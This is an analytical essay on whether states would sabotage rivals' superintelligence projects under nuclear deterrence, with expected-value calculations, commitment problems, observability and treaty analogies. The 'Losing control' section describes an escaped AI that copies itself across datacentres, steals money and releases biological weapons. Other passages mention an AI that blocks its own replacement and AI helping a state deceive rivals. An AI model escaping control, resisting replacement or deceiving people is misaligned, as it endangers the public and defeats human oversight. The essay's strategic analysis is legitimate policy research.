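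An attack on the command network could in principle disable all of a country's nuclear forces at once. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that autonomous weapons could knock out command posts very quickly, and Winter-Levy considers AI-assisted hacking the most plausible danger and the hardest to assess. The American network has more than 150 separate systems, though, and some countries' command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. Retaliation might also go ahead without orders from the capital. British submarines carry a letter in which the prime minister may order the commander to fire if Britain no longer exists, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so that it could retaliate after losing its leaders.

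Missile defence would have to stop the remaining missiles. According to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at each incoming missile, it could engage 11 missiles and would have about a 63 per cent chance of stopping them all, assuming that the interceptors fail independently and the enemy uses no decoys. The MAIM paper concedes that the American missile defence programme of the 1980s never came close to producing an impermeable shield. Even against a perfect shield, a state could try to smuggle warheads into the attacker's cities.

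AI could also help the defender hide its weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues treat AI-generated deception as a threat to nuclear deterrence. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports that Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, holds the opposite view. He thinks such deception would preserve deterrence by preventing an attacker from knowing where the weapons are. Both effects are possible, but the attacker needs to know much more than the defender, because it has to locate a whole arsenal while the defender only has to work out who attacked it.

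### How sure an attacker would have to be

A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the AI race, shows how quickly doubt makes a disarming strike unattractive. The attacker should strike only if the prize is worth more than

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the probability of disarming the rival, D the damage from a nuclear war if the attempt fails, and I the cost of making it. Suppose D is 100 and I is small enough to ignore. With a 90 per cent chance of success, the prize must be worth more than 11. With a 50 per cent chance it must be worth more than 100, and with a 10 per cent chance more than 900.

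The paper uses this formula to contrast a nuclear standoff with the AI race, where it assumes the loser cannot threaten retaliation because the winner dominates it in every domain. Winter-Levy, Lalwani and Fearon reject that assumption. If the loser's missiles still work, the nuclear formula would also apply to a winner that wanted to conquer it.

The formula treats a strike as either a complete success or a complete failure, but strategists have long disagreed about how much partial success matters. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think it makes little difference whether an attacker destroys 90 per cent of an arsenal or none of it, since the remainder would still be devastating. American governments have long taken the other view, known as damage limitation, that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. China had about 600 warheads in 2025, by the Pentagon's estimate,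 so a strike that was 95 per cent effective would leave about 30. Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, summarises her guests as saying that even such a strike would not change the stakes. Thirty warheads would surely deter most leaders, but might not deter a government with good missile defences and a strong belief in damage limitation. The value of b in the inequality therefore depends partly on a political judgement about how much damage the rival would accept.

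### A surprise attack in peacetime

The most detailed argument on the other side comes from Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists six things an attacker must do. It must

- prevent the victim from launching its missiles on warning of an attack,
- find and destroy its submarines,
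- find and destroy its mobile launchers,
- destroy its missile silos,
- intercept whatever survives, and
- overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

He argues that cost, not physics, has made this impossible so far. If AI did most of the design and engineering work, a country with a big lead could build radar satellites, underwater drones and interceptors in numbers nobody can afford today, even without superintelligence. He sets the scenario in the mid-2030s and assumes AI that can do most office work and programming.

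Pimpale considers an attack "out of the blue" in peacetime the most feasible scenario. Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons when not on alert, so nearly all their weapons are at known locations, apart from a few submarines at sea. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under 10 minutes, while he thinks leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a response. Very accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders more willing to consider an attack. About 100,000 interceptors in orbit would then target any missiles launched by the surviving forces. He estimates that a country could prepare such an attack within two to five years of gaining a sufficient lead in AI.

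This counters part of the case for secure retaliation, because an attacker would not have to search a continent for launchers parked in their garages. It would still have to find every submarine, or rely on its missile defences to stop the warheads from any it missed. Pimpale accepts that the scheme depends on missile defence to be viable.

Pimpale's figures for the cost of missile defence are not very reassuring for an attacker. In his example, an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, until AI cuts the interceptor's price a hundredfold, to $100,000. But the same article forecasts that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. The interceptor would then cost as much as the missile, and decoys are cheaper still. Even a tenfold reduction looks hard to achieve. Pimpale examines the accounts of two rocket companies and finds that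 31 to 51 per cent of their spending goes on producing what they sell. Eliminating everything else, including research and administration, would cut costs by a factor of only two or three. Most of a tenfold reduction would therefore have to come from production, where he also expects savings because it employs engineers and buys overpriced components. Defence contractors may also have more waste to remove.

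The surprise also depends on the victim not being on alert. A government frightened enough of its rival's AI to consider sabotage would presumably send some launchers and submarines out on patrol first. But keeping all its forces on high alert for a decade would raise the risk of an accident, so planners can still reasonably worry about a peacetime attack. Pimpale claims only that the attack may become technically feasible, which does not show that a superintelligence would probably defeat retaliation.

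### What secure retaliation does to the case for sabotage

Suppose the saboteur believes a rival's superintelligence would have a 10 per cent chance of defeating its retaliation, instead of 60 per cent. The overt cyberattack in the earlier example still has an even chance of working and a 5 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war. Its expected gain falls from 9 to 1.5, but its expected loss is still 7, so sabotage is no longer worthwhile.

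Even gentler methods of attack are no longer worthwhile, because the nuclear weapons that protect a saboteur from reprisal also remove most of its reason to attack. Covert sabotage, which looked clearly worthwhile before, now has an expected gain of 0.6 and an expected loss of 1.

A state could also wait. If its rival needed several years to build satellites and interceptors after winning the AI race, the state would see some of the danger coming and could respond to that. Pimpale warns against relying on this, because sabotage such as destroying a training run achieves little once the rival has trained AI that is far ahead. A state that waits for proof that its nuclear forces are in danger may therefore be too late to stop the AI that endangers them.

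### Dominance that leaves the missiles alone

The calculation so far assumes that a superintelligence harms the state that loses the race only if it defeats nuclear retaliation. But a state might overpower its rivals even while their nuclear deterrent still works. This subnuclear dominance could be bad enough on its own to justify sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues write that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities", whatever happens to the nuclear balance.

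If the rival were certain to gain subnuclear dominance whenever its superintelligence failed to defeat retaliation, the overt cyberattack would be worthwhile again once the loss from subnuclear dominance exceeded about 24, two-fifths of the 60 assigned to complete domination. If the rival had only an even chance of gaining subnuclear dominance, the loss would have to be about 49. A loss that large is hard to believe for a state that still governs itself and can destroy its enemy's cities.

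Nuclear weapons would also limit what the dominant state could do with its advantage. Winter-Levy says states have a very poor record of coercing nuclear-armed opponents with sanctions, hacking or propaganda, though he accepts that AI may produce new forms of pressure that nuclear weapons would not deter.

The dominant state could act more freely in disputes that matter less than survival. China might lose any prospect of taking Taiwan, along with most of its influence in Asia, without ever being able to make a believable nuclear threat. Its leaders might rate that loss at 24 or more. Or they might prefer it to a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war, since they could hope to catch up later. Subnuclear dominance is therefore a real motive for sabotage, but probably a stronger one for cheap, discreet sabotage than for sabotage that could start a war.

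### Losing control

A secure nuclear arsenal does not protect a country from an AI that nobody controls. Deterrence works by threatening something the other side values. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escaped system that copies itself to scattered datacentres, steals money to pay for more, and eventually uses robots to release biological weapons. The country that built it would also have lost control of it. Retaliating against that country would kill millions of people and might not stop the AI.

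This gives a state a reason for sabotage unrelated to the nuclear balance. Suppose it sees a 30 per cent chance that a completed superintelligence would escape, and that an escape would be as bad as a nuclear war, a loss of 100. Preventing that adds 7.5 to the expected gain from an overt cyberattack, raising it from 1.5 to 9 and making the attack worthwhile again. (The exact total is about 8.6, because a rival that has lost control of its AI can't use it to dominate anyone.) Covert sabotage now has an expected gain of about 3.5, compared with a loss of 1.

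Fearon's argument does not cover this motive. He lists AI with its own agency among the security problems others have raised, and says he has no considered view on it. Delaney counts the motive in favour of his first premise, since an escaped superintelligence would be no better for China than American domination.

A worried state also cannot solve the problem by holding back. Under mutual assured destruction, a state helps keep the peace by not attacking. In the AI race, however, according to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, waiting does not reduce the likelihood of catastrophe, because the rival may cause it anyway.

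The figure of 7.5 assumes that successful sabotage removes the danger, but sabotage usually only delays a project. If engineers used the extra time to halve the risk of escape, the sabotage would prevent half the expected harm, and the total gain would be a little over 5, again below the loss of 7. The delay is worth more if governments use it to negotiate or make AI safer, and almost nothing if the rival rebuilds and tries again with the same methods.

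Sabotage also addresses only some of the ways to lose control of AI. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a gradual loss, in which companies and armies come to depend on AI they can't switch off, and a deliberate one, in which a single person releases a dangerous system. Attacking a rival's largest datacentres would do little to prevent either. Sabotage is best suited to preventing the accident they fear most, an intelligence recursion that escapes human control.

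A government with this motive should be just as worried about its own recursion. If China sabotaged American AI while building a superintelligence itself, Washington would conclude that China wanted to win, and would be more likely to escalate. Delaney expects that if China were frightened enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably also agree to limit its own. That would make it easier for the United States to stop, and an American president could say the country was slowing down because of its own safety concerns.

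### What leaders believe about their forces

All these calculations depend on the saboteur's beliefs, which may be wrong. Karl Mueller, a political scientist who also contributed to the RAND and Perry World House volume, stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers think AI can do. Kreps and colleagues explain that fear of a disarming strike could prompt a preventive attack even if such a strike is not technically feasible. So even if Fearon is right about the weapons, China could sabotage an American project because its leaders do not share his confidence.

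Tracking technology could weaken a state's confidence that it could retaliate well before anyone could carry out a disarming strike. A defence ministry can't easily check how much of its arsenal a rival's AI has located. Shanahan (2025) warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that such doubts could increase the incentive to strike first.

Leaders can also be too confident in their nuclear deterrent. Other countries would notice 100,000 interceptors in orbit, but Winter-Levy points out that they might not notice if an American AI became much better at interpreting data that the United States already collects. China would then have a strong reason to sabotage the AI project but wouldn't know it.

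Most governments will probably be unsure which experts to believe. Suppose one group tells a leader that a superintelligence would have a 10 per cent chance of defeating retaliation, and another group says 60 per cent. Leaving aside subnuclear dominance and loss of control, the overt cyberattack is worthwhile only if the leader gives the second group nearly three-quarters of the weight. Leaders may also find the danger of acting easier to picture than the danger of waiting. Winter-Levy observes that states know what nuclear war looks like, but nobody knows what life would be like after a rival won the AI race.

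The state building the AI has to judge its rival's beliefs too. If Washington thinks Chinese submarines are safe, it may assume that Beijing thinks so too and take Chinese threats of sabotage less seriously. China could correct that assumption by announcing that American AI might soon disarm it, but this would cast doubt on its own nuclear deterrent. It could avoid this problem by saying instead that it feared an AI nobody could control, provided that Washington believed it.

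## If superintelligence can defeat nuclear retaliation

A state that fears losing its nuclear deterrent has more reason to sabotage a rival's AI project. But if the fear is justified, the state can threaten sabotage only for a limited time, because a rival that no longer has to worry about nuclear retaliation has much less to fear from a saboteur.

### How the threat expires

Suppose state B is building a superintelligence that will be able to defeat nuclear retaliation, and state A is trying to stop it by threatening sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja write that B could end up able to "obliterate its rivals and seize total geopolitical power". They use this possibility to explain why A would want to sabotage the project, but it also affects whether A is still able to do so.

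If B could use superintelligence to destroy A's arsenal or intercept everything A launched, A's nuclear weapons would no longer protect it from reprisal, and B could punish sabotage as harshly as it liked. B's threat of massive retaliation, which sounds like a bluff today because carrying it out would be suicidal, would become easy to believe. This is an inference from how nuclear weapons protect a saboteur now.

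A would also lose the top of its escalation ladder. David Abecassis, who wrote the MIRI essay, thought MAIM would probably have to rely on threats of this kind, either to attack non-AI assets or to begin general hostilities. It is a further inference that these threats would lose their force once B could defend itself. In the earlier calculation, sabotage that worked half the time needed an extra penalty worth more than the prize. If it worked only one time in five, the penalty would have to exceed four times the value of the prize, and A would need to find a penalty that large just as its most destructive weapons stopped working.

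B's datacentres would become harder to attack too. Mazarr came closest to saying this when he argued that a state which reached superintelligence before it was attacked could prevent the attack altogether. The details are inferred. Interceptors that can stop missiles heading for B's cities could presumably stop missiles heading for its datacentres. Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, presumes that AI good enough to transform hacking would also transform cyber defence, for instance by quickly finding and disabling every intrusion. But A would still have some chance of success, because a missile shield doesn't stop anyone from cutting a fibre-optic cable. Delaney lists hiring American criminals to do that among China's options.

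All this gives A a reason to attack early. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, warns that if a state believes a rival will soon have AI able to neutralise its nuclear deterrent, the pressure to strike first "could become overwhelming", even on incomplete information. He finds the Cold War only partly reassuring, because the superpowers had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction and to build up military contacts, while AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months.

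### The deadline in numbers

The earlier inequality, s × p × b × W > e × N + c, shows what happens to A's threat as B's project advances. The values of s, b and e change, while p (0.5), W (60), N (100) and c (2) stay the same.

| Stage of B's project | Chance sabotage works (s) | Chance superintelligence defeats retaliation (b) | Chance sabotage leads to nuclear war (e) | Expected gain | Expected cost |
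|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is unsure about its deterrent | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 9 | 7 |
| A expects to lose its deterrent | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 13.5 | 7 |
| B's defences are largely in place | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 5.4 | 17 |

A's threat is most believable in the second row, where A expects the worst but can still prevent it at a tolerable risk. By the third row, A's gain from carrying out the threat has fallen to 5.4 and its loss has risen to 17, so B can ignore the threat.

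Either of the last two changes would be enough to make A lose more than it gained by acting. If B's datacentres became better protected but B still feared nuclear retaliation, A would gain 5.4 and lose 7. If the datacentres stayed exposed but B no longer feared retaliation, A would gain 13.5 and lose 17. A would therefore have to watch for both changes and act before the first one happened.

A desperate government might still attack after the deadline. Suppose A thinks B has a 10 per cent chance of launching a disarming strike whatever A does. Sabotage then adds only 5 percentage points to the risk of nuclear war, and the loss from it falls back to 7. If A also thinks the project has a 90 per cent chance of success, the gain is about 9.7 and sabotage is worthwhile again. Such an attack would come too late to deter B, and B would have every reason to respond with the strike that A feared.

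After the deadline, B could also sabotage A. Mueller, writing in Kreps and colleagues, points out that preventive attack might appeal to a state that already had advanced AI and wanted to keep its lead. If A could not retaliate, B could wreck A's datacentres whenever A seemed to be catching up. Only A would then have reason to fear sabotage, so MAIM would no longer be mutual.

### Why B cannot promise restraint

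B might offer to leave A's government and territory alone and share the economic benefits if A lets it finish its superintelligence. A might prefer that deal to a risk of nuclear war, if it could believe B.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why such deals fail. War destroys lives and property, so two rational states should both do better by agreeing beforehand on roughly the division a war would produce. One reason they sometimes fight anyway is a commitment problem, meaning that at least one of them could not be held to the agreement later. Fearon argues that preventive war between rational states results from this problem, and that a change in relative power alone is not enough to cause it.

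In a simple example, A and B are arguing over something worth 100, of which 10 will arrive before B has superintelligence and 90 afterwards. If they fought now, each would have an even chance of winning everything and would lose 10 in the fighting, so each can expect 40 from a war. Both would do better with an even split, which would give each 50.

But B will be far stronger later. Suppose A would then have only a 5 per cent chance of winning a war. If A fought for the remaining 90, it would gain an expected 4.5 and lose 10, so it would not fight and B could keep all 90. B can promise today that it will still share, but nothing will force it to. It can hand over only the first 10 in advance. A therefore fights now, because fighting brings it 40 and waiting brings it 10, even though both states would have preferred the even split.

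In this example, A fights only if the damage it would suffer from war is less than 40. A nuclear war would do far more damage than that, so while B can still retaliate, A would rather accept its decline. Sabotage gives A another choice. Suppose sabotage works half the time, preserves the even split when it works, and carries risks equivalent to a loss of 7. A can then expect 23, more than it would get by waiting. The commitment problem may therefore lead to sabotage between nuclear powers more often than to open war, provided that sabotage does not itself start a war.

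*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence. States normally keep their agreements partly because other states would punish them for cheating, with worse trade terms or fewer military partners. The essay gives better than even odds that the only state to develop superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, roughly what the MAIM paper calls a strategic monopoly. Other states could then no longer punish it. On this view, rivals could accept a state's superintelligence if that state could guarantee not to use it against them, but it can't give that guarantee.

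Fearon doesn't expect the commitment problem to arise in this form. He does not discuss it in his 2025 chapter for Kreps and colleagues, where he argues that advanced AI will not remove a nuclear state's ability to retaliate. A state that keeps this ability can still resist when B breaks its word, at least over anything it considers vital. Fearon's earlier theory is most useful for working out what follows if his 2025 forecast is wrong.

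Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would bind it after it gained such an advantage. He considers building the promise into the AI. Its developers could train it to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to create a replacement without the same rule. He suspects that the United States would not want to constrain itself that much. China would also have to inspect the system closely enough to confirm that it had the rule. And an AI that prevented its developers from replacing it would be hard to distinguish from one they had lost control of.

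The LessWrong essay also suggests that AI might produce reliable lie detectors, which leaders could use to prove they meant to keep a treaty. That would help with the present leaders, but not with their successors, who would inherit the superintelligence without having made the promise.

A may have to rely on B's self-interest instead. Delaney points out that a state strong enough to subdue any rival can still lose a lot by doing so. The United States might prefer to spend its resources on rapid growth and keep trading with China, and if a few Chinese missiles were likely to survive, some American cities would remain at risk. These considerations might well restrain the United States, but Chinese leaders would be risking their country's independence by relying on them.

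MAIM avoids the commitment problem by trying to prevent the change in power. If A can stop B from building superintelligence, it doesn't have to believe anything about how B would use it. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly argue that wary rivals would be unlikely to accept an agreement to pause development without some way to detect and stop cheating. But this approach depends entirely on A's ability to see what B is doing in time to stop it.

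### Whether A would see the deadline coming

Fearon's other main explanation for war is private information, which each side has reason to misrepresent. States usually want to look strong. The LessWrong essay gives the example of the Soviet Union, which supposedly flew the same aircraft over a military parade more than once so that foreigners would overestimate its air force. A state close to superintelligence would have an incentive to look weak, since looking strong might get its datacentres attacked.

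In his AI Frontiers essay on MAIM's observability problem, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold says he thinks governments will watch the wrong things. Chips, computing power and datacentres are fairly easy to count, but progress also depends on new algorithms and model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which it had developed for much less than leading American models cost, and senior American officials said they were surprised.

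R1 shows that an intelligence service can underestimate a rival that is catching up cheaply. It is weaker evidence that a service would miss an intelligence recursion, because a recursion would probably need a lot of computing power. But according to the LessWrong essay, a rival's abilities are likely to become harder to judge from outside as developers keep their best models private for longer.

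Arnold worries about both kinds of mistake. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, wrongly conclude that it was racing to superintelligence, and attack. Or it might fail to notice a powerful new design and do nothing. Avoiding one mistake makes the other more likely. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival starts a recursion this year, and that spies would detect a real one 80 per cent of the time but raise a false alarm in 20 per cent of years without one. In 100 such years, they would raise 8 correct alarms and 18 false ones, so more than two-thirds of alarms would be wrong. If the spies required stronger evidence, they might cut the false alarm rate to 5 per cent but detect only half of real recursions. About half of their alarms would then be correct.

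A government unsure how close a rival is to superintelligence can wait for better evidence or attack based on the evidence it has. In Arnold's account, waiting too long is so dangerous that the government may decide to risk retaliation. If the rival expects to be attacked as soon as it seems close to superintelligence, it has a reason to attack first, and the government knows that too. Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, makes the related observation that a strategy of protecting one's own AI industry can extend to destroying a rival's means of attack before the rival uses them, at some risk of starting a major war.

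Fearon thinks a leader is unlikely to launch a premeditated disarming strike just because AI has made one more likely to succeed, since nobody could test it beforehand and the gains would seldom justify the risk. He worries more about a severe crisis or the start of a war, when each side may fear that the other is about to strike.

Spying might calm these fears, but it can also add to them. Arnold notes that the Cold War superpowers tolerated some espionage, but that botched missions still nearly caused dangerous escalation. Espionage against AI projects has an extra problem, because the information a spy needs to judge a project's progress may also help the spy's own country copy it. B therefore could not easily tell whether A was monitoring B's progress or trying to win the race.

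Arnold thinks China may, for now, find it easier to monitor American AI projects than the United States does to monitor Chinese ones, because American developers have weak security and Chinese companies have closer ties to their government and are harder to infiltrate. Delaney expects China to follow American projects closely. If the United States leads, this advantage would help China, the country with the greater need to see the deadline for acting.

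Even if superintelligence could defeat nuclear retaliation, China might not recognise this. Delaney reports that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Even with an accurate picture of American research, they could misjudge how it would affect the balance of power. Mueller suggests in Kreps and colleagues that Beijing might be content to let the Americans develop superintelligence first, expecting to copy the technology and use it better. Beijing might also doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private company. If China thought this way, it would see no deadline for acting and would be unlikely to threaten anyone over superintelligence.

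### Red lines and the speed of a recursion

MAIM's proposed red line is the start of an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks expects a recursion to take months and to be easy enough to notice and disrupt. Abecassis replies that others think one could plausibly move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. He also thinks waiting for a recursion leaves almost no margin for error. The red line would permit AI that writes software on its own, but the same system might soon be able to write a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal.

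Hendrycks and Khoja take his objection to be about a recursion lasting "days to weeks", but his essay doesn't give that figure. They answer that most projections are for months to years, which would leave plenty of time for sabotage. Arnold considers faster possibilities, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of a "fast takeoff" that lasts minutes, hours or days. Delaney agrees with Hendrycks and Khoja that months to years is likely. He adds that a very fast recursion would take China by surprise, while a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive lead.

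The figures from Anthropic fit a gradual start better than a sudden one. They are weaker evidence of what would happen after the last human left the process, which is the period the two sides disagree about.

Even a recursion that takes months might not leave enough time for everything A is supposed to do under MAIM. If the recursion lasts six months, A's spies need two months to detect and confirm it, and the government needs another to agree on a warning and deliver it, three months remain. In that time, A is supposed to start with mild sabotage, wait to see whether B stops, and only then try something harsher. It might fit in two or three attempts. If the recursion lasted only two months, A would confirm it just as it ended. A government that expected this would be tempted to skip the warning and the mild sabotage, which are meant to keep a crisis under control.

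An earlier red line would give A more time. Abecassis proposes drawing it at the production of advanced chips or at the concentration of computing power needed for leading models. Both are easier to monitor than research, though limiting them would delay some of the benefits of AI. He considers the options in between unpromising, because a line based on a particular dangerous ability would be hard to enforce without restricting AI in general. A model built to be good at programming will probably be good at AI research as well. Developers also can't predict exactly what a new model will be able to do, and they can make it much more capable after its initial training.

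Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a recursion may be too close to superintelligence to work as a red line. In that case, they say, inspections and other transparency measures could help states commit to earlier lines with wider safety margins. This would solve the timing problem if the inspections existed. But Abecassis's objection that A can't force B to accept inspections by threatening a project A can't identify also applies here.

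An earlier red line also makes the threat harder to believe. Suppose A threatens to attack as soon as B begins assembling the chips. Sabotage might work 80 per cent of the time, but the project might have only a 20 per cent chance of ever reaching superintelligence. With b at 0.6 and W at 60, the expected gain is about 5.8, less than the 7 A would lose by attacking. A would be risking a nuclear war to stop a project that would probably have failed anyway. To make an early red line credible, A would need a way to enforce it at a smaller loss to itself, which might include restricting the supply of chips.

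Kreps and colleagues disagree about whether slower progress would be safer. Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter that the danger comes mainly from a long period in which nobody knows how far anyone has got, so a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Brundage thinks the speed itself is dangerous, because competitors cut corners and have little time to correct misunderstandings. A shorter race would give a state whose nuclear threat is about to stop working less time to attack, whether by mistake or for good reason. But Kreps's argument also requires transparency, and B has little incentive to be open if openness invites sabotage.

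### Whether the race or the scheme is to blame

Hendrycks and Khoja agree with Arnold that poor visibility and sudden advances make conflict more likely, but they blame the race, not MAIM, for this and for premature attacks. They consider escalation "unavoidable" if states are rational and nobody arranges cooperation.

They are right that the deadline does not come from MAIM. A would fear losing its deterrent even if nobody had written about MAIM, and the commitment problem would be just as severe. Fearon described that problem three decades before MAIM was proposed. Critics who blame MAIM for the deadline have to show that it makes the deadline worse.

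Brundage offers some support for the idea that organised threats are safer. He accepts that a coalition might, in extreme cases, threaten military action against a state whose AI endangered everyone. He distinguishes this from a panicked first strike because the state would have broken well-defined safety and security standards, which the coalition would be enforcing. Without such standards, each government would have to guess what the others would tolerate. Agreeing on a red line first would therefore move MAIM away from the first strike Brundage fears and closer to the coalition he describes.

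But some of MAIM's effects could shorten the deadline. A developer that expects sabotage has a reason to hide its progress and to finish quickly. Arnold suggests that a state might spread false information to make its AI look less advanced, with help from the AI itself. These incentives exist in any race, but they grow stronger as the threat of sabotage becomes more explicit. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state gives itself away if it refuses transparency and fortifies its projects. That may be true of a state that builds a bunker, but one that falsely reports disappointing results would be much harder to catch.

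Whether MAIM helps on balance depends on how much of it governments adopt. With inspections, A would learn about a recursion sooner and could escalate slowly. If governments adopted only the threats, B would become more secretive and A would have no better information. Hendrycks and Khoja say that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaties and that more stable forms include verification and enforcement. The minimal form would be the easiest to reach but would do the least to ease the deadline.

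They concede that a state like Russia might prefer preventive war, which shows why the deadline matters. Russia has few AI projects of its own to bargain with, and a superintelligence might neutralise the nuclear arsenal that is its main source of power. If its hackers and spies failed, Russia would have only the most dangerous options left, and those would become less useful every month.

Hendrycks and Khoja mention Russia to illustrate the dangers of a race without cooperation, and they present MAIM as a way to reduce those dangers. MAIM could do this by keeping the milder options open, so that a weak state did not lose hope. But an agreement between the United States and China would not necessarily reassure Russia. If the two leading states agreed to develop superintelligence slowly and together, Russia would still lose its deterrent later, with two stronger states on the other side. To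 remove Russia's motive for war, the agreement would have to give it a share of the benefits or some assurance about its security. Any assurance that depended on the leading states' future restraint would bring back the commitment problem.

### How long retaliation has to last

MAIM requires A's nuclear deterrent to be credible only when A carries out the sabotage and for as long afterwards as B might want revenge. If the sabotage succeeds, B won't have the superintelligence that would have defeated A's missiles, so the sabotage also preserves the deterrent that protects A from retaliation.

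Since B can rebuild, A may have to do this more than once. If A has an 80 per cent chance of noticing and stopping each attempt at superintelligence in time, it has about a 51 per cent chance of stopping all of three attempts and a 33 per cent chance of stopping all of five. Stopping every attempt is more realistic if MAIM has to last only a few years, as Hendrycks and Khoja intend. But B has less reason to negotiate seriously if it thinks A's threat will soon expire, so A's bargaining position is best well before the deadline.

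A's arsenal might also become vulnerable before any recursion begins. If Pimpale is right that a disarming strike would not require superintelligence, B could weaken A's protection through ordinary AI progress and a large industrial programme without crossing the red line. MAIM would have had no recursion to deter during that time, but A would find it more dangerous to enforce the red line when B did cross it.

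A could respond by improving its nuclear forces, as states have done before. Fearon notes in Kreps and colleagues that American missile defence, and withdrawal from the treaty that limited it, appear to have encouraged Russia to develop weapons that such defences can't stop, such as Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo. Such weapons could postpone the deadline without an attack on any datacentre, although Fearon warns that the resulting arms race would be costly and might be dangerous in its own way.

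The order of events could also favour A, because B might finish its superintelligence and still need years to build the weapons that would defeat retaliation. Mueller expects militaries to take more than a few years to adopt advanced AI widely. During that time, destroying the original datacentre would achieve little if B had copied the AI to other sites, so sabotage would no longer be an effective threat, but nuclear retaliation would still be credible. A could then threaten the factories and launch sites that B needed for its new weapons, but attacking military targets in a nuclear-armed country would carry a greater risk of war than corrupting a training run would have earlier.

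## Keeping AI projects vulnerable or making states resilient

Proposals for making the AI rivalry safer differ on whether AI projects should be easy or hard to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to leave them exposed so that the threat of sabotage stays believable. Two strategies from RAND would instead reduce the gains from attacking AI projects by protecting them. Wildeford and Delaney describe a harsher version that adds a threat of massive retaliation.

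### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues use the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union as their model. The treaty limited each country to two sites with up to 100 interceptors each for shooting down incoming warheads. One site could defend the capital and the other a field of missile silos. A 1974 protocol cut this to a single site. The treaty banned any defence of the whole country, and any interceptors at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Each side checked on the other with its own satellites.

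A missile defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles a rival had left after a disarming strike, so a country that built one could seem to be preparing to strike first. The rival could respond by building more missiles, which would probably cost less than the interceptors. Both governments gave up little by leaving their cities exposed, and doing so made retaliation more certain. The United States completed its one permitted site, in North Dakota, and closed it in 1976 after a few months of full operation.

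Hendrycks and colleagues propose similar understandings that states will not fortify their AI projects. They consider burying a large datacentre prohibitively expensive, but worry that even a rumour of a buried datacentre could frighten a rival into attacking. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, raise the same possibility and suggest banning datacentres in bunkers or on submarines.

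Satellites could probably help enforce a ban on bunkers about as well as they helped enforce the ABM Treaty. In 1983 an American satellite spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the radar broke the treaty. Satellites can't detect better cybersecurity, though, and companies need good security to keep criminals and terrorists out. Barnett and Scher point out that the security of AI projects would have to be strong enough to stop non-state groups but weak enough for governments to spy on and sabotage each other's projects. As AI makes ordinary hackers more capable, the range of security levels that meets both requirements will presumably shrink.

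A more basic difference is that the treaty left cities exposed but allowed each side to protect its weapons. It put no limits on submarines or hardened silos, and permitted interceptors around some silos. Exposed cities gave neither side a reason to attack first, because destroying them would not stop the other side from retaliating. The proposal would leave datacentres exposed, which does create a reason to attack first, since a rival gains most by wrecking a datacentre before it has finished its work.

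The treaty ended in June 2002, when the United States withdrew after giving six months' notice, because the Bush administration wanted defences against countries such as North Korea. China was never a party to it. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a nationwide missile shield, since named Golden Dome, that is meant to include interceptors in space.

Thirty years is still much longer than Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to last, so the treaty's end doesn't ruin the parallel. The way it ended is more worrying, because the United States withdrew when it was far stronger than Russia and thought it had more to gain from defences than from the agreement. A state pulling ahead in AI could reason the same way. If its research had sped up by then, it could also extend its lead considerably during a six-month notice period.

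An agreement to leave datacentres exposed could in principle work between states without nuclear weapons. But if one party started building a bunker, the other would have to sabotage the site or accept it, and a state that chose sabotage would rely mainly on its nuclear arsenal for protection against reprisal. A nationwide missile shield would also cover datacentres, so a ban on bunkers would do little to preserve the threat of missile strikes unless states also restored limits on missile defence like those in the original ABM Treaty, though cyberattacks would still be possible.

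### Remote sites, clear thresholds and more cyberweapons

Both superpowers put many of their missile silos far from large cities. Hendrycks and colleagues propose doing the same with large datacentres, so that an attack on one would not endanger a city. Developers, however, choose sites for other reasons, such as electricity supply. The Colossus 2 datacentre, for example, is in Memphis, which has about 600,000 inhabitants.

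If a remote datacentre had its own power station, sabotage would be less likely to black out homes and hospitals. It would then look less like the attacks on civilian infrastructure that the United States has said it might answer with nuclear weapons. But a lower risk of nuclear war also makes an attack more tempting, as the stability-instability paradox would predict. In the earlier example, a missile strike had an expected gain of 14.4 and an expected loss of 25, mostly because it carried a 20 per cent chance of nuclear war. If remote siting cut that chance to below about 9 per cent, the strike would become worthwhile.

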